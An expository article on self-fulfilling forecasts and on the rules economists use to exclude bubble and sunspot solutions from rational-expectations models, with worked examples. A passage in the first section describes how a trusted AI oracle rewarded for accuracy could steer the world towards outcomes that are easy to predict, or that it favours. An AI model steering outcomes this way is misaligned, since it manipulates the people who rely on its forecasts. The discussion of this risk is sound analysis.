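# Minimal state variable and determinacy criteria for excluding bubble and sunspot forecasts

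## Forecasts that help bring about what they predict

A self-fulfilling forecast helps to cause the outcome it predicts. The usual example is a bank run. The sociologist Robert Merton illustrated the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent and well run, but one Wednesday a false rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Some of them queue to withdraw their money, which alarms others into joining the queue, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent and the rumour has become true. Merton added that whoever makes such a prediction can cite the collapse as proof that he was right from the beginning, although the bank would have lasted for years if people had ignored him.

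Predictions about people often help bring about what they predict, unlike predictions about nature. An astronomer who announces the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Predictions about people can also defeat themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this feedback made accurate economic forecasting impossible in general, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. His argument received a mathematical reply in 1954.

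### The response function

The reply uses the response function, which gives the outcome that follows from each possible forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the forecast and y is the outcome after people have heard the forecast and acted on it. The outcome may be a quantity, such as a price, or the probability of an event. A forecast is self-consistent if it is correct after people have acted on it, so that ŷ = R(ŷ). Such a forecast is a fixed point of R. In Merton's parable, "the bank will fail" and "the bank will stay open" are both self-consistent.

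The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps to himself, from a public prediction, which can alter events. The correct private and public predictions can differ, as an election with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a candidate will win 60% of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast (the no-report baseline), and that some voters favour underdogs, so she loses a quarter of a point for every percentage point by which a published forecast puts her above 50%. If the published forecast is ŷ percent, her share of the vote in percent is R(ŷ) = 60 − 0.25(ŷ − 50). A pollster who publishes the privately correct figure of 60% will look wrong, because she will then win 57.5%. The correct public forecast is 58%, since 60 − 0.25 × 8 = 58.

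### Why a correct public prediction exists

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a figure like this 58% exists under weak conditions. Herbert Simon proved the same in a separate paper that year. Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers react to a price forecast. Simon studied elections in which voters either join the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the expected loser (an underdog effect).

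Both papers use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The standard form of the theorem is that any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex region into itself has at least one fixed point. When the forecast and outcome are single numbers between 0 and 1, elementary calculus is enough to prove this. The gap between outcome and forecast, R(ŷ) − ŷ, cannot be negative at a forecast of 0, because the outcome cannot be below 0, and it cannot be positive at a forecast of 1, because the outcome cannot be above 1. If R is continuous, the gap is also continuous, so it must be zero for some forecast between 0 and 1, inclusive.

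Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same argument with a drawing. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome runs up the side. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks every point where the outcome equals the forecast. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal somewhere.

Without continuity, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose that an event is certain to happen if the forecast probability is below 50%, and certain not to happen otherwise. The curve then jumps over the diagonal, and no single number is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class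 of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recovered a positive result by letting the forecaster randomise. In the jumping example, if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 49% and 50%, the event happens half the time and the average forecast is 49.5%, half a point below the true rate. Perdomo proved that learning algorithms can find randomised predictors that match outcomes on average, both overall and under a chosen collection of finer tests. The proof requires only that outcomes lie in a bounded range, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

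The 1954 papers did not settle how a forecaster would find the correct prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far suppliers will believe him. In the election above, if only half as many voters reacted to the forecast, the self-consistent figure would be about 58.9% instead of 58%, so a forecaster who misjudged his credibility would get it wrong.

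### One crossing or three

The proofs show that the curve meets the diagonal at least once, but they don't limit how many times. The election curve is a straight line that falls from 72.5% at the left edge of the square to 47.5% at the right edge, and it meets the diagonal once, at 58%. Any continuous response that falls as the forecast rises also meets the diagonal exactly once, because a falling curve cannot meet a rising line twice.

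Self-fulfilling forecasts produce rising curves, which can cross several times. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how hard everybody works and how much money arrives. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all come true, though 0.8 only precariously.

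On the square, this curve starts a little above the bottom left corner, since the company has some chance even if the oracle announces zero. It crosses below the diagonal at 0.1 and stays below until 0.8, where it crosses above. At 0.9 it crosses below again, and it ends just short of the top right corner. One formula with this shape is

R(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

The formula gives a true chance of about 0.45 for an announcement of 0.5, so that forecast is wrong. An announcement of exactly 0.8 is correct, but repeatedly correcting a nearby one moves it further from 0.8. If the oracle announces 0.75, the true chance is about 0.745. If it then announces 0.745, the true chance is slightly lower again, and repeated corrections bring the forecast down to 0.1. Starting from 0.85, corrections raise it to 0.9. The founder's product and market are the same whether the forecast ends at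 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9.

### Rational expectations

*Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) turned self-consistency into a general assumption about how people forecast. Muth hypothesized that people's expectations match, on average, the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Since the theory includes the effects of expectations, this requires expectations to lie on the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it leads to.

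Muth's example was a crop that nobody can store. Farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price. Let p be the market price and pᵉ the price that farmers expect, both measured as deviations from normal. Buyers demand −βp, farmers supply γpᵉ + u, and u stands for the weather. Setting demand equal to supply gives

p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β.

When the weather is average, u is zero, and the response function relating the actual price to the expected price is a straight line with slope −γ/β. Suppose β = 2 and γ = 1. If farmers expect a price 10 above normal, they supply 10 extra units, and the price has to fall to 5 below normal before buyers will take them. The actual price matches the expected price only when farmers expect the normal price.

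Muth expected farmers to find the theory's forecast because of the profit motive. If the theory could predict prices much better than farmers do, someone who knew it could run a farm, or sell forecasts to farmers, and make money until the advantage disappeared. He did not claim that farmers solve equations or that their forecasts are perfect, but he pointed to surveys in which an industry's average expectation was more accurate than naive extrapolation. Older "cobweb" models had assumed that farmers extrapolate in this way, expecting last year's price to return. In those models, farmers usually get the direction wrong. When they expect a high price, the model predicts a low one.

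If Muth is right, a public prediction of Grunberg and Modigliani's kind has no substantial effect unless it rests on inside information, because people already expect what the theory predicts. But his assumption only places expectations at a crossing, and doesn't determine which one if there are several. Muth's simple crop market has a single crossing because the outcome falls as the forecast rises. In other markets, the outcome rises with the forecast. In *Rational Expectations*, Sargent gives the example of people rushing to abandon a currency they expect to lose value, which helps to make it lose value.

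### Fundamentals, bubbles and sunspots

Economists classify self-consistent forecasts by what they depend on. Fundamentals are the variables that enter a model's equations directly, not just because people expect them to matter. The weather in Muth's crop market is a fundamental because it changes the harvest whatever people believe. Most economic forecasts cover a path of future values, and a fundamental solution is a self-consistent path that depends only on fundamentals. If a share will pay $5 a year forever and the interest rate is 5%, the fundamental solution is a constant price of $100.

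A bubble is a component added to the fundamental solution that persists only because people expect it to. The same share can trade at $110 if buyers expect to resell it next year for $110.50, because the dividend and the gain together give them their 5%. The extra $10 is the bubble, which has to grow by 5% a year. As long as everybody expects that growth, their forecasts are correct.

A sunspot is a random signal that has no effect on fundamentals but moves outcomes because people expect it to. If traders believe that shares fall whenever a certain coin lands tails, and sell when it does, their selling lowers share prices. The false rumour about the Last National Bank worked in a similar way, since it contained no information about the bank's assets.

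The past has already fixed the current value of a predetermined variable, such as the number of factories standing today. A jump variable can take any value today in response to expectations. One example is the share price of the company that owns the factories, which can move within minutes of a forecast. New expectations can change how many factories the company builds next, but not how many it has now, so a bubble or a sunspot has to enter the economy through a jump variable.

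### The predictor's choice

In Merton's parable, thousands of depositors together determine whether there is a bank run. A single predictor that everybody trusts could determine such an outcome through its forecast. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes) considers a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise; if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Both forecasts are valid, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the oracle gives.

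Rewarding the founder's oracle for accuracy does not ensure that it picks a good outcome. Suppose that the oracle must give a self-consistent answer and that its trainers score it by squared error, as is common. A self-consistent forecast p then has an expected error of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the answer 0.8 and 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. The answers 0.1 and 0.9 therefore score equally well, although the company will probably fail after the first and succeed after the second. If the lowest answer were 0.05, its expected error would be 0.0475, and the forecast that all but ensures failure would score best. Rubi and Johannes worry about this pull towards whatever is easiest to predict, which need not be good for anybody. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the general mechanism steering: a predictor can reduce its error by learning how the world is, but also by pushing the world towards a state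 that is easier to predict.

A predictor's forecasts can agree with outcomes even when other forecasts would have been better. If a forecast of 50% makes every case a coin toss, it matches the frequency of outcomes exactly but gives its reader no information. Perdomo proved that a predictor can pass every bounded test of this agreement and still have an average squared error at least as large as any alternative's, when each is measured on the outcomes it produces. Such a predictor is also performatively stable, meaning that it is optimal for the data its own deployment generates, so those data give no reason to replace it.

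It is uncertain how far real systems would exploit this freedom. Rubi and Johannes note that an oracle trained on historical data has seen no cases in which its own prediction affected the outcome, so its training does not determine how it will handle them. Heitzig's concern applies even if the oracle has no bad goal to begin with. Any rule for choosing among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 helps decide the founder's future on grounds that were not in her question, and a capable system could learn to use a loosely specified rule to steer towards outcomes it favours. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values instead of choosing one.

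Economists encountered the same problem of multiple self-consistent forecasts much earlier. When Muth let traders store the crop, his equations also had solutions in which the price grows without limit, and he kept the bounded one. Macroeconomists later wrote general rules for discarding self-consistent forecasts unrelated to fundamentals. The two main ones are Bennett McCallum's minimal state variable criterion and the determinacy conditions of Olivier Blanchard and Charles Kahn.

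## Writing down every self-consistent path of a linear model

Both rules discard solutions from a list, so the list has to be complete before either rule can be trusted. One equation is enough to show how to write it. Whelan (2025), in *Solving Models with Rational Expectations*, notes that many economic models take the form

y(t) = a·E[y(t+1)] + x(t).

Here y(t) is today's outcome, such as a price, and x(t) is a fundamental, such as a dividend. E[y(t+1)] is the forecast of tomorrow's outcome, averaged over everything that might happen given what people know today. If the forecast rises by 1, today's outcome rises by a. Tomorrow's outcome depends in turn on a forecast for the day after, so a self-consistent forecast has to cover a whole path.

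### Solving forward

The equation will also hold tomorrow, so its right-hand side, moved one period ahead, can replace E[y(t+1)]:

y(t) = x(t) + a·E[x(t+1)] + a²·E[y(t+2)].

This step relies on the law of iterated expectations. People cannot expect to hold a different forecast tomorrow from the one they hold today, because they would already have changed it. Repeating the substitution N times gives a sum of current and expected fundamentals, plus a leftover term, a^N·E[y(t+N)]. If that term shrinks to zero as N grows, only the sum remains, which is the fundamental solution, y*(t).

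Take a share that pays a dividend of 1 every period, when investors can earn 5% elsewhere. They will pay a price P(t) at which the dividend and the expected resale price together return 5%:

P(t) = (1 + E[P(t+1)]) / 1.05.

Here a is 1/1.05, or about 0.952, and the sum comes to 20. The next 50 dividends account for 18.26 of that. The other 1.74 is the present value of reselling the share for 20 after 50 periods.

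The sum is finite only if dividends grow more slowly than the interest rate, as the lecture slides *Solving Linear Rational Expectations Models* state. If the next dividend were 1 and later ones grew by 3% a period, the share would be worth 50. At 5% growth the sum would be infinite.

### Adding a bubble

Nothing in the equation itself makes the leftover term vanish. Suppose that y*(t) + b(t) is also a solution. Substituting it into the equation and cancelling the fundamental part leaves

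b(t) = a·E[b(t+1)], or E[b(t+1)] = b(t)/a.

Adding any b that satisfies this condition to the fundamental solution gives another solution. Every solution has this form, because the difference between any two solutions satisfies the same condition.

For the share, 1/a is 1.05, so the bubble has to grow by 5% a period on average, like the bubble in the earlier $110 share. If it starts at 1, the share costs 21. After 50 periods the bubble is about 11.5 and the price about 31.5. After 100 periods the bubble is about 131.5, or 87% of the price. The leftover term never vanishes on this path. A resale price of 31.5 in 50 periods is worth 2.74 today, compared with 1.74 for the bubble-free price of 20. The difference equals the initial bubble of 1, however far ahead the resale is.

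The condition restricts only the bubble's average, so the bubble can also respond to news:

b(t+1) = b(t)/a + z(t+1),

where z is any signal that people expect to be zero on average. Diba and Grossman (1983), in *Rational Asset Price Bubbles*, accordingly divided a solution into a fundamental component, a deterministic bubble that grows from its starting value, and a stochastic bubble built up from such signals. The signal can be a coin toss. It can also be genuine news about dividends, if traders give that news more weight than the sum of expected dividends justifies.

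Some of these paths satisfy the equation but make no economic sense. If the share's bubble started at −1, the expected price would be below zero after 62 periods, and nobody can rationally expect that, because shareholders can throw a worthless share away. Diba and Grossman (1988) went further in *The Theory of Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices*, concluding that any share-price bubble must have existed since the first day of trading. If the bubble is zero today, its average tomorrow must also be zero, and a quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. The argument does not apply to variables such as inflation, which can fall below zero.

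### Bubbles that collapse

A bubble that grows forever is implausible. Olivier Blanchard (1979), and then Blanchard and Mark Watson (1982), described bubbles that everybody expects to burst at some unknown date. The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation* explains that rational investors might still hold the asset because, while the bubble lasts, it grows fast enough to compensate them for the risk of a crash.

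Suppose that the bubble survives each period with probability q and otherwise falls to zero. Its average growth factor must still be 1/a, so a surviving bubble must grow by a factor of 1/(aq). With an interest rate of 5% and q = 0.9, this factor is 1.05/0.9, or about 1.167. A buyer who pays 21 has a 90% chance of holding a share worth about 21.17 next period and a 10% chance of holding one worth 20. The average is 21.05, and the dividend of 1 brings the total to 22.05, which is 5% more than the buyer paid.

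Such a bubble lasts ten periods on average. The chance that it lasts 50 is about 0.5%, but by then it would have grown from 1 to about 2,225. Multiplying that size by the unrounded probability gives an expected bubble of about 11.5 after 50 periods, the same as for the bubble that never bursts. The average grows without limit even though almost every bubble ends early, which is one reason bubbles are hard to detect in price data.

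Blanchard and Watson's version lets a new bubble begin after a crash, through a random term that averages zero. Diba and Grossman objected that this term could never be negative once the old bubble had gone, so it would have to be zero. By their argument, a share-price bubble can burst, but no new one can start afterwards.

### Extra solutions that stay bounded

Now let a = 2, and set x to zero so that fundamentals never change. The fundamental solution is y = 0 in every period. Since 1/a is now 0.5, the extra solutions are

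y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + ζ(t+1),

where ζ is any signal with an average of zero given what people already know. Let ζ be +1 if a coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails. Starting from zero, heads raises y to 1. People then expect 0.5 for the next period, because the next toss averages out, and twice that forecast is 1, so the outcome agrees with the equation. The same check works after every toss. So y keeps moving with the coin, always between −2 and 2. This is a sunspot solution, and it is stationary, meaning that its statistical pattern does not change over time once the effect of the starting point has faded.

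Sunspot solutions can also jump between a few fixed values. Evans and Honkapohja (2001), in *Expectational Stability of Stationary Sunspot Equilibria in a Forward-looking Linear Model*, studied both this kind and solutions like the one above, in which each value depends on the last. For a = 2, y can switch between 1 and −1, with a 75% chance of keeping its current value each period. When y is 1, the forecast is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and doubling it gives 1 again. The two values could equally be 10 and −10, since the model does not determine the size of the swings.

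The size of a determines how large a departure from fundamentals people must expect tomorrow to support a given departure today. When a is 0.952, today's price moves by slightly less than the forecast, so a bubble of 1 today requires an expected bubble of 1.05 tomorrow and a larger one the day after. When a is 2, today's outcome moves by twice the forecast, so an expected departure of 0.5 supports a departure of 1, and 0.25 supports 0.5. In general, the extra solutions explode on average if a is between −1 and 1, and fade if it lies outside that range. At exactly 1 or −1, their expected size stays the same. In a model with several variables, the roots of the whole system play the role of 1/a.

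Bianchi and Nicolò (2017), in *A Generalized Approach to Indeterminacy in Linear Rational Expectations Models*, use an inflation model that shows how a could be as large as 2. The nominal interest rate equals expected inflation plus a real interest rate, r, which is outside the central bank's control. The bank sets the nominal rate at φ times current inflation, with everything measured as a deviation from normal. Equating the two and dividing by φ gives

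π(t) = (1/φ)·E[π(t+1)] + (1/φ)·r(t),

where π is inflation. If the bank raises its rate by only half a point for each point of inflation, φ is 0.5 and a is 2. Suppose that a sunspot raises inflation by one point while r stays at zero. The bank raises the nominal rate by half a point, which is consistent with people expecting half a point of inflation next period. Inflation then fades by half each period, unless another sunspot arrives, and people's forecasts are right on average throughout.

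There are grounds for caution about such cases. Mussa (1984), in *Rational Expectations Models with a Continuum of Convergent Solutions*, examined five models with infinitely many bounded solutions, including one in which people value the future more than the present. In every case he found that the solutions did not respond to the expected future path of fundamentals in an economically sensible way. The inflation model has a similar weakness. When φ is 0.5, its solutions can be written as

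π(t) = 0.5·π(t−1) − r(t−1) + η(t),

where η is an unpredictable forecast error. Inflation depends on past inflation and the past real rate, and news about future real rates affects it only if people happen to let that news into η. Solving forward does not help much, because the weights on future values of x would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that the distant future would matter more than the present. Mussa's objection is a reason to doubt that these solutions describe real economies, but they still satisfy the equation and belong on the list.

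### Solutions that a narrow search misses

Economists often solve these models by guessing the form of the solution and then finding coefficients that satisfy the model. Gauthier (2004), in *Determinacy in linear rational expectations models*, describes this as assuming that people believe a certain law of motion, working out what happens if they forecast with it, and requiring the outcome to follow that same law. This method finds only solutions of the guessed form.

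McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, gives an example in which the money supply grows at a constant rate, people hold less money when they expect inflation, and random shocks affect how much they want to hold. Guessing that inflation depends on a constant and the current shock gives one solution. Adding last period's inflation to the guess gives a second, in which inflation is multiplied by 1.25 each period for a typical value of the model's main parameter. Adding last period's shock as well gives infinitely many more, because any coefficient on that shock then satisfies the equations.

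The a = 2 model has hidden solutions of this kind even without a coin. Let x now be an unpredictable shock with an average of zero. Guessing that y is a multiple of the current shock gives only y(t) = x(t). But y can also react twice as strongly, so that a shock of 1 raises y to 2 and people expect 0.5 next period. This is consistent because 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The excess over the first solution then halves each period. Lubik and Schorfheide, in *Computing Sunspots in Linear Rational Expectations Models*, show that some standard solution methods miss some solutions because they restrict forecast errors, and that when there are many bounded solutions, the model does not determine how strongly forecast errors respond to fundamental shocks.

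Assuming that the solution is linear can hide other solutions. In 1991 Kenneth Froot and Maurice Obstfeld described "intrinsic" bubbles, which depend non-linearly on fundamentals and require no outside signal. Suppose, for example, that each period the dividend D rises or falls by about 22.4%, with equal probability. Its average does not change, so the fundamental price is 20D. The average of D², however, grows by 5% a period, the rate at which a bubble must grow. The price can therefore be 20D + cD² for any positive c. If c is 1 and D rises from 1 to 1.224, the price overreacts to the good news, rising by 23.7% when the dividend rises by only 22.4%.

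This bubble depends only on the dividend, so checking that a price responds only to fundamentals would not exclude it. Traders' expectations, not dividends, determine its arbitrary part, c. McCallum acknowledged that when he first defined his criterion in 1983, he had mistakenly assumed that linear models have only linear solutions. He later made linearity an explicit requirement.

A bubble need not be explosive, though people often assume it is. McCallum uses "bubble" for any component added to the fundamental solution, whether or not it grows. By that definition, the solutions for a = 2 contain bubbles too. Because these solutions are bounded, discarding explosive paths removes none of them, and infinitely many self-consistent forecasts remain. For the share, bubbles are explosive on average, and discarding explosive paths leaves only the price of 20.

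## Counting unstable roots to find a unique stable path

The share price model and the inflation model each had one jump variable and one root, 1/a. A root of 1.05 left one bounded path for the share price, while a root of 0.5 left infinitely many for inflation. *The Solution of Linear Difference Models under Rational Expectations* (Blanchard and Kahn, 1980) extended this comparison to linear models with any number of variables. A root is unstable if its absolute value is greater than 1. *How to Get the Blanchard-Kahn Form from a General Linear Rational Expectations Model* (Boucekkine, Le Van and Schubert, 1996) states that a model has a unique non-explosive solution if and only if it has as many unstable roots as jump variables.

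### Finding the saddle path

Let k be a firm's capital and q its share price, both measured as deviations from normal. Capital is predetermined and the share price can jump. Suppose that

k(t+1) = 0.9·k(t) + 0.1·q(t)

E[q(t+1)] = 0.1·k(t) + 1.2·q(t).

Each period, 10% of any excess capital wears out, and the firm builds more when its share price is high. Rearranging the price equation gives q(t) = (E[q(t+1)] − 0.1·k(t)) / 1.2. Today's price is therefore tomorrow's expected price minus the profits lost to extra capital, all discounted at 20%.

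The procedure starts by stacking the variables, predetermined ones on top, and collecting the coefficients in a matrix, here [0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 1.2]. The model's roots are the eigenvalues of this matrix. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which some combination of the variables grows every period. For a two-by-two matrix, they solve a quadratic equation:

λ² − 2.1λ + 1.07 = 0.

The characteristic equation is λ² − 2.1λ + 1.07 = 0, where 2.1 is the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.9 + 1.2, and 1.07 is the determinant, 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.1. Its roots are about 0.87 and 1.23. Only the second root is unstable, and one variable can jump, so there is exactly one non-explosive path.

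To find that path, define u = q + 0.303k. The two equations imply that E[u(t+1)] = 1.23·u(t), so unless u is zero, people must expect it to grow by 23% a period forever. Because k is already fixed, only q can adjust to make u zero, which requires q = −0.303k, the saddle path.

If k is 10, the share price q has to start at −3.03. Next period k is 8.70 and q is −2.63, and both keep shrinking toward zero by 13% a period. If traders set the initial price at −3 instead, an error of less than 1%, the equations still hold in every period and the traders' forecasts are still correct, but after 50 periods k is about 244 and q is about 804.

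Fundamentals enter through u. Adding a dividend, x(t), to the numerator of the price equation changes the condition for u to E[u(t+1)] = 1.23·u(t) − x(t). This has the same form as the share-price equation, and solving it forward gives a discounted sum of expected dividends. If traders learn today that x will be 1 for a single period, five periods from now, q rises at once by 1/1.23⁶, or about 0.29, and capital starts to respond next period.

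Larger models work the same way. The online tutorial *Linear rational expectations models* solves one in which output and inflation can jump, while the interest rate and two persistent shocks are predetermined. Two of its five roots are complex, 1.07 ± 0.09i, and produce oscillations. The size of a complex root is its distance from zero, here about 1.08, which is why economists describe unstable roots as lying "outside the unit circle". The other three roots are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.65, so the two unstable roots match the two jump variables.

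### Too few unstable roots, or too many

Replacing 1.2 with 0.8 in the matrix gives roots of about 0.96 and 0.74. Both are below 1, so no path explodes and stability places no restriction on q. Starting from k = 10, the share price could be 5 or −5. After 50 periods, k would be about 1.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, and would eventually return to zero in both. A coin toss could also move q up or down by 1 every period, as in the sunspot solutions for a = 2, because the effect of each toss fades.

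Klein (2000), in *Using the generalized Schur form to solve a multivariate linear rational expectations model*, notes that an economist can always remove this freedom by setting a jump variable's starting value and forecast errors from outside the model. This makes the count match, but only by having the economist choose the path.

Replacing 0.9 with 1.1 in the original matrix gives roots of about 1.04 and 1.26. The system now has two explosive combinations but only one variable that can jump. If k is 10, setting q to −6.18 stops the faster explosion, but k still grows by 3.8% a period and reaches 65 after 50 periods. No choice of q returns the system to normal unless k is already zero.

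### The rank condition

A matching count is necessary but not sufficient for a unique stable path. With the matrix [1.2, 0; 0, 0.9], capital grows by 20% a period whatever the share price, and the share price returns to normal whatever its starting value. There is one unstable root and one jump variable, so the count matches. But the unstable combination is k alone, which q cannot influence. If k starts at 10, it explodes for every q. If k starts at zero and no shock disturbs it, every q leads to a non-explosive path.

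Finding a saddle path means setting the unstable combinations to zero and solving for the jump variables. This is possible only if the rank condition holds. With one jump variable, its weight in u must not be zero. With several, the weights form a square matrix that must have an inverse.

| Matrix | Roots | Unstable roots | Jump variables | Non-explosive paths from k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 1.2] | 0.87 and 1.23 | 1 | 1 | One |
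| [0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.8] | 0.96 and 0.74 | 0 | 1 | Infinitely many |
| [1.1, 0.1; 0.1, 1.2] | 1.04 and 1.26 | 2 | 1 | None |
| [1.2, 0; 0, 0.9] | 1.2 and 0.9 | 1 | 1 | None |

Christopher Sims's paper, also called *Solving Linear Rational Expectations Models*, replaced the count with separate conditions for existence and uniqueness. Both concern forecast errors, the surprises in variables such as q. A stable solution exists if these surprises can offset every shock to the unstable combinations. It is unique if the need to offset those shocks also determines everything else the surprises affect. The matrix [1.2, 0; 0, 0.9] fails both conditions because no surprise can offset a shock to k, and surprises in q can be any size.

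### Singular systems

Blanchard and Kahn's method requires a model that expresses each expected future value in terms of current values. Boucekkine and colleagues point out that models hardly ever start in this form. A single equation without a future value prevents this. Suppose an economist adds the firm's market value to the k and q model as v(t) = k(t) + q(t). The matrix that multiplies next period's variables then has a row of zeros, so it has no inverse, and the model is singular. It's easy to substitute v out by hand here, but a large model can contain dozens of such equations.

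Klein and Sims both avoid this problem with the generalized Schur, or QZ, decomposition. It keeps separate matrices for next period's variables and current ones, and transforms both so that all entries below their diagonals are zero. Each root is then the ratio of two diagonal entries. For the equation that defines v, the next-period entry is zero, so the root is infinite. Klein counts infinite roots as unstable. Since v can jump, the enlarged model has two unstable roots, 1.23 and infinity, and two jump variables, so the stable path is still unique.

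The tutorial has a similar case, in which the central bank follows an optimal policy and the interest rate appears in only one equation. Treating the interest rate as predetermined gives two unstable roots, 1.38 and infinity, which matches the number of jump variables. Treating it as a jump variable adds another infinite root and leaves the solution unchanged. The computer printed the extra root as roughly 4.8 quadrillion because rounding error had turned a zero into a tiny number.

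Klein's method still requires the economist to list the variables whose starting values and forecast errors come from outside the model. Sims's method works this out from the equations, which helps when a combination of variables is predetermined but no single variable in it is.

Some singular models have no usable solution at all. King and Watson (1998), in *The solution of singular linear difference systems under rational expectations*, showed that a unique stable solution requires the rank condition and one further condition, which ensures that the equations do restrict the variables. Muth's crop market illustrates it:

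p(t) = θ·(price expected last period) + shock.

Muth solved this by hand, but the lecture slides on solving these models show that Blanchard and Kahn's method cannot solve it, while the methods for singular systems can. The exception is θ = 1. If nobody can predict the shock, the response function then coincides with the diagonal, so every forecast is correct on average and the equation does not restrict the expected price. In the earlier version of Muth's market, θ was −0.5.

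### Reading a solver's message

Economists rarely do these calculations by hand. Many use Dynare, a free program. Villemot (2009) describes its algorithm as essentially a variation on the methods of Klein, Sims and Harald Uhlig. If there are fewer unstable roots than jump variables, the program reports indeterminacy. If there are more, it reports that no stable solution exists.

An indeterminacy message can also appear when the number of unstable roots equals the number of forward-looking variables. In Annaïg's post on Dynare's forum, *Blanchard Kahn conditions*, the program found six of each and then stopped with the message "indeterminacy due to rank failure". In the thread *Question about the Blanchard Kahn conditions*, a reply to another user whose numbers matched explains that the count and the rank condition must both hold. The word "indeterminacy" can mislead in such cases. For [1.2,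 0; 0, 0.9], the immediate problem is that capital explodes, and choosing q cannot prevent it.

An economist who finds that a model is open to sunspots may want to check how it was entered into the program. Sims warns about equations that contain the expected future value of one variable and the actual future value of another. If the economist replaces the expectation with an actual value plus a forecast error, the equation no longer shows which future value was expected, and the program may report indeterminacy that the original model does not have.

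Numerical settings can also change the number of unstable roots. Boucekkine and colleagues tested the German part of an International Monetary Fund model, which grew from 46 to 62 equations once they had rewritten its longer leads and lags. Their program treated numbers below a cut-off as zero. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, it found ten unstable roots, including one of about 269,099, which is more likely to be a numerical artifact than a feature of the German economy. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁷, that root disappeared, along with one forward-looking variable. The number of unstable roots therefore matched the number of forward-looking variables both times, and the conclusion did not change.

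### What justifies discarding explosive paths

Rational expectations alone do not rule out explosive paths. When the tutorial simulates the model without imposing the saddle path, expectations are correct throughout, yet the variables have clearly exploded after 150 periods.

The main formal argument for excluding bubbles is the transversality condition. If a household that plans over an infinite future is making the best use of its money, the present value of the wealth it expects to hold at a future date shrinks towards zero as that date gets further away. If a share trades at 21 when its dividends are worth 20, a shareholder who would otherwise keep it forever can gain 1 by selling it. If every investor looks ahead forever, they all want to sell, so 21 cannot be the market price. The argument is weaker for an investor who expects to leave the market next year and cares only about the resale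 price.

Real quantities also face physical limits. If q starts slightly below the saddle path, k eventually falls below zero, but a firm cannot own a negative number of machines. If q starts too high, the firm eventually needs more machines than the economy can produce. Traders who understand this cannot expect either path to continue, so neither is a self-consistent forecast once the model includes these limits.

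Prices measured in money often face no comparable limit. A central bank can add zeros to its banknotes, and the price level can double every year without using up any resource. John Cochrane starts from this difference in his objection to the standard account of how interest-rate policy controls inflation.

Even for real quantities, the transversality condition and the usual count can disagree. Blanchard and Kahn's test uses a threshold of 1 for the roots, whereas transversality compares growth with the discount rate. Investors in the k and q model discount at 20%, so for the matrix [1.1, 0.1; 0.1, 1.2], transversality excludes the root of 1.26 but not the root of 1.04. With the threshold at 1.2, the model has one excluded root for one jump variable and therefore a unique admissible path, q = −0.618k, on which both variables move away from normal by 3.8% a period. The lecture slides treat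 roots of exactly 1 as stable for a related reason. However, most of these models are linear approximations that are accurate only near normal conditions, so a path that moves far from normal may run into limits or equilibria that the linear equations omit.

Sims identified a further mismatch in models with several assets, where transversality limits a household's total wealth but not its holding of each asset. A household could borrow against one asset to buy another, with both positions growing exponentially while the difference between them stayed modest. A program that only counts roots would discard this growth as explosive, so the economist could miss a source of indeterminacy. Sims proposed stating which combinations of variables must stay bounded, then checking whether each large root affects any of them.

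The count is most reliable when the whole model describes one optimisation problem. Klein notes that in a standard class of such problems, the roots come in reciprocal pairs after an adjustment for discounting, so there are always as many stable roots as predetermined variables unless some roots have a size of exactly 1. In a business-cycle model from Boucekkine and colleagues, a planner chooses consumption, work and investment with a discount factor of 0.992. The roots are 1.055 and 0.956, and their product is 1.008, or 1/0.992, as the pairing implies. Rewriting the model with different variables changed the matrix but not the roots. The inflation model, where the central bank's rule determines the root, has no such guarantee.

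### A selection rule added to the model

Okano (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods*, argues that economists should treat the Blanchard–Kahn conditions as a rule for selecting a solution, separate from the model itself. (DSGE models are the large forward-looking models that many central banks use.) Okano divides the work into three parts. The specification contains the equations and constraints. An operator feeds expectations about the future back into current outcomes, and its fixed points are the self-consistent paths. The selection rule picks one of these paths. The Blanchard–Kahn rule sets every explosive component to zero, takes the predetermined variables as given, and calculates the jump variables from them.

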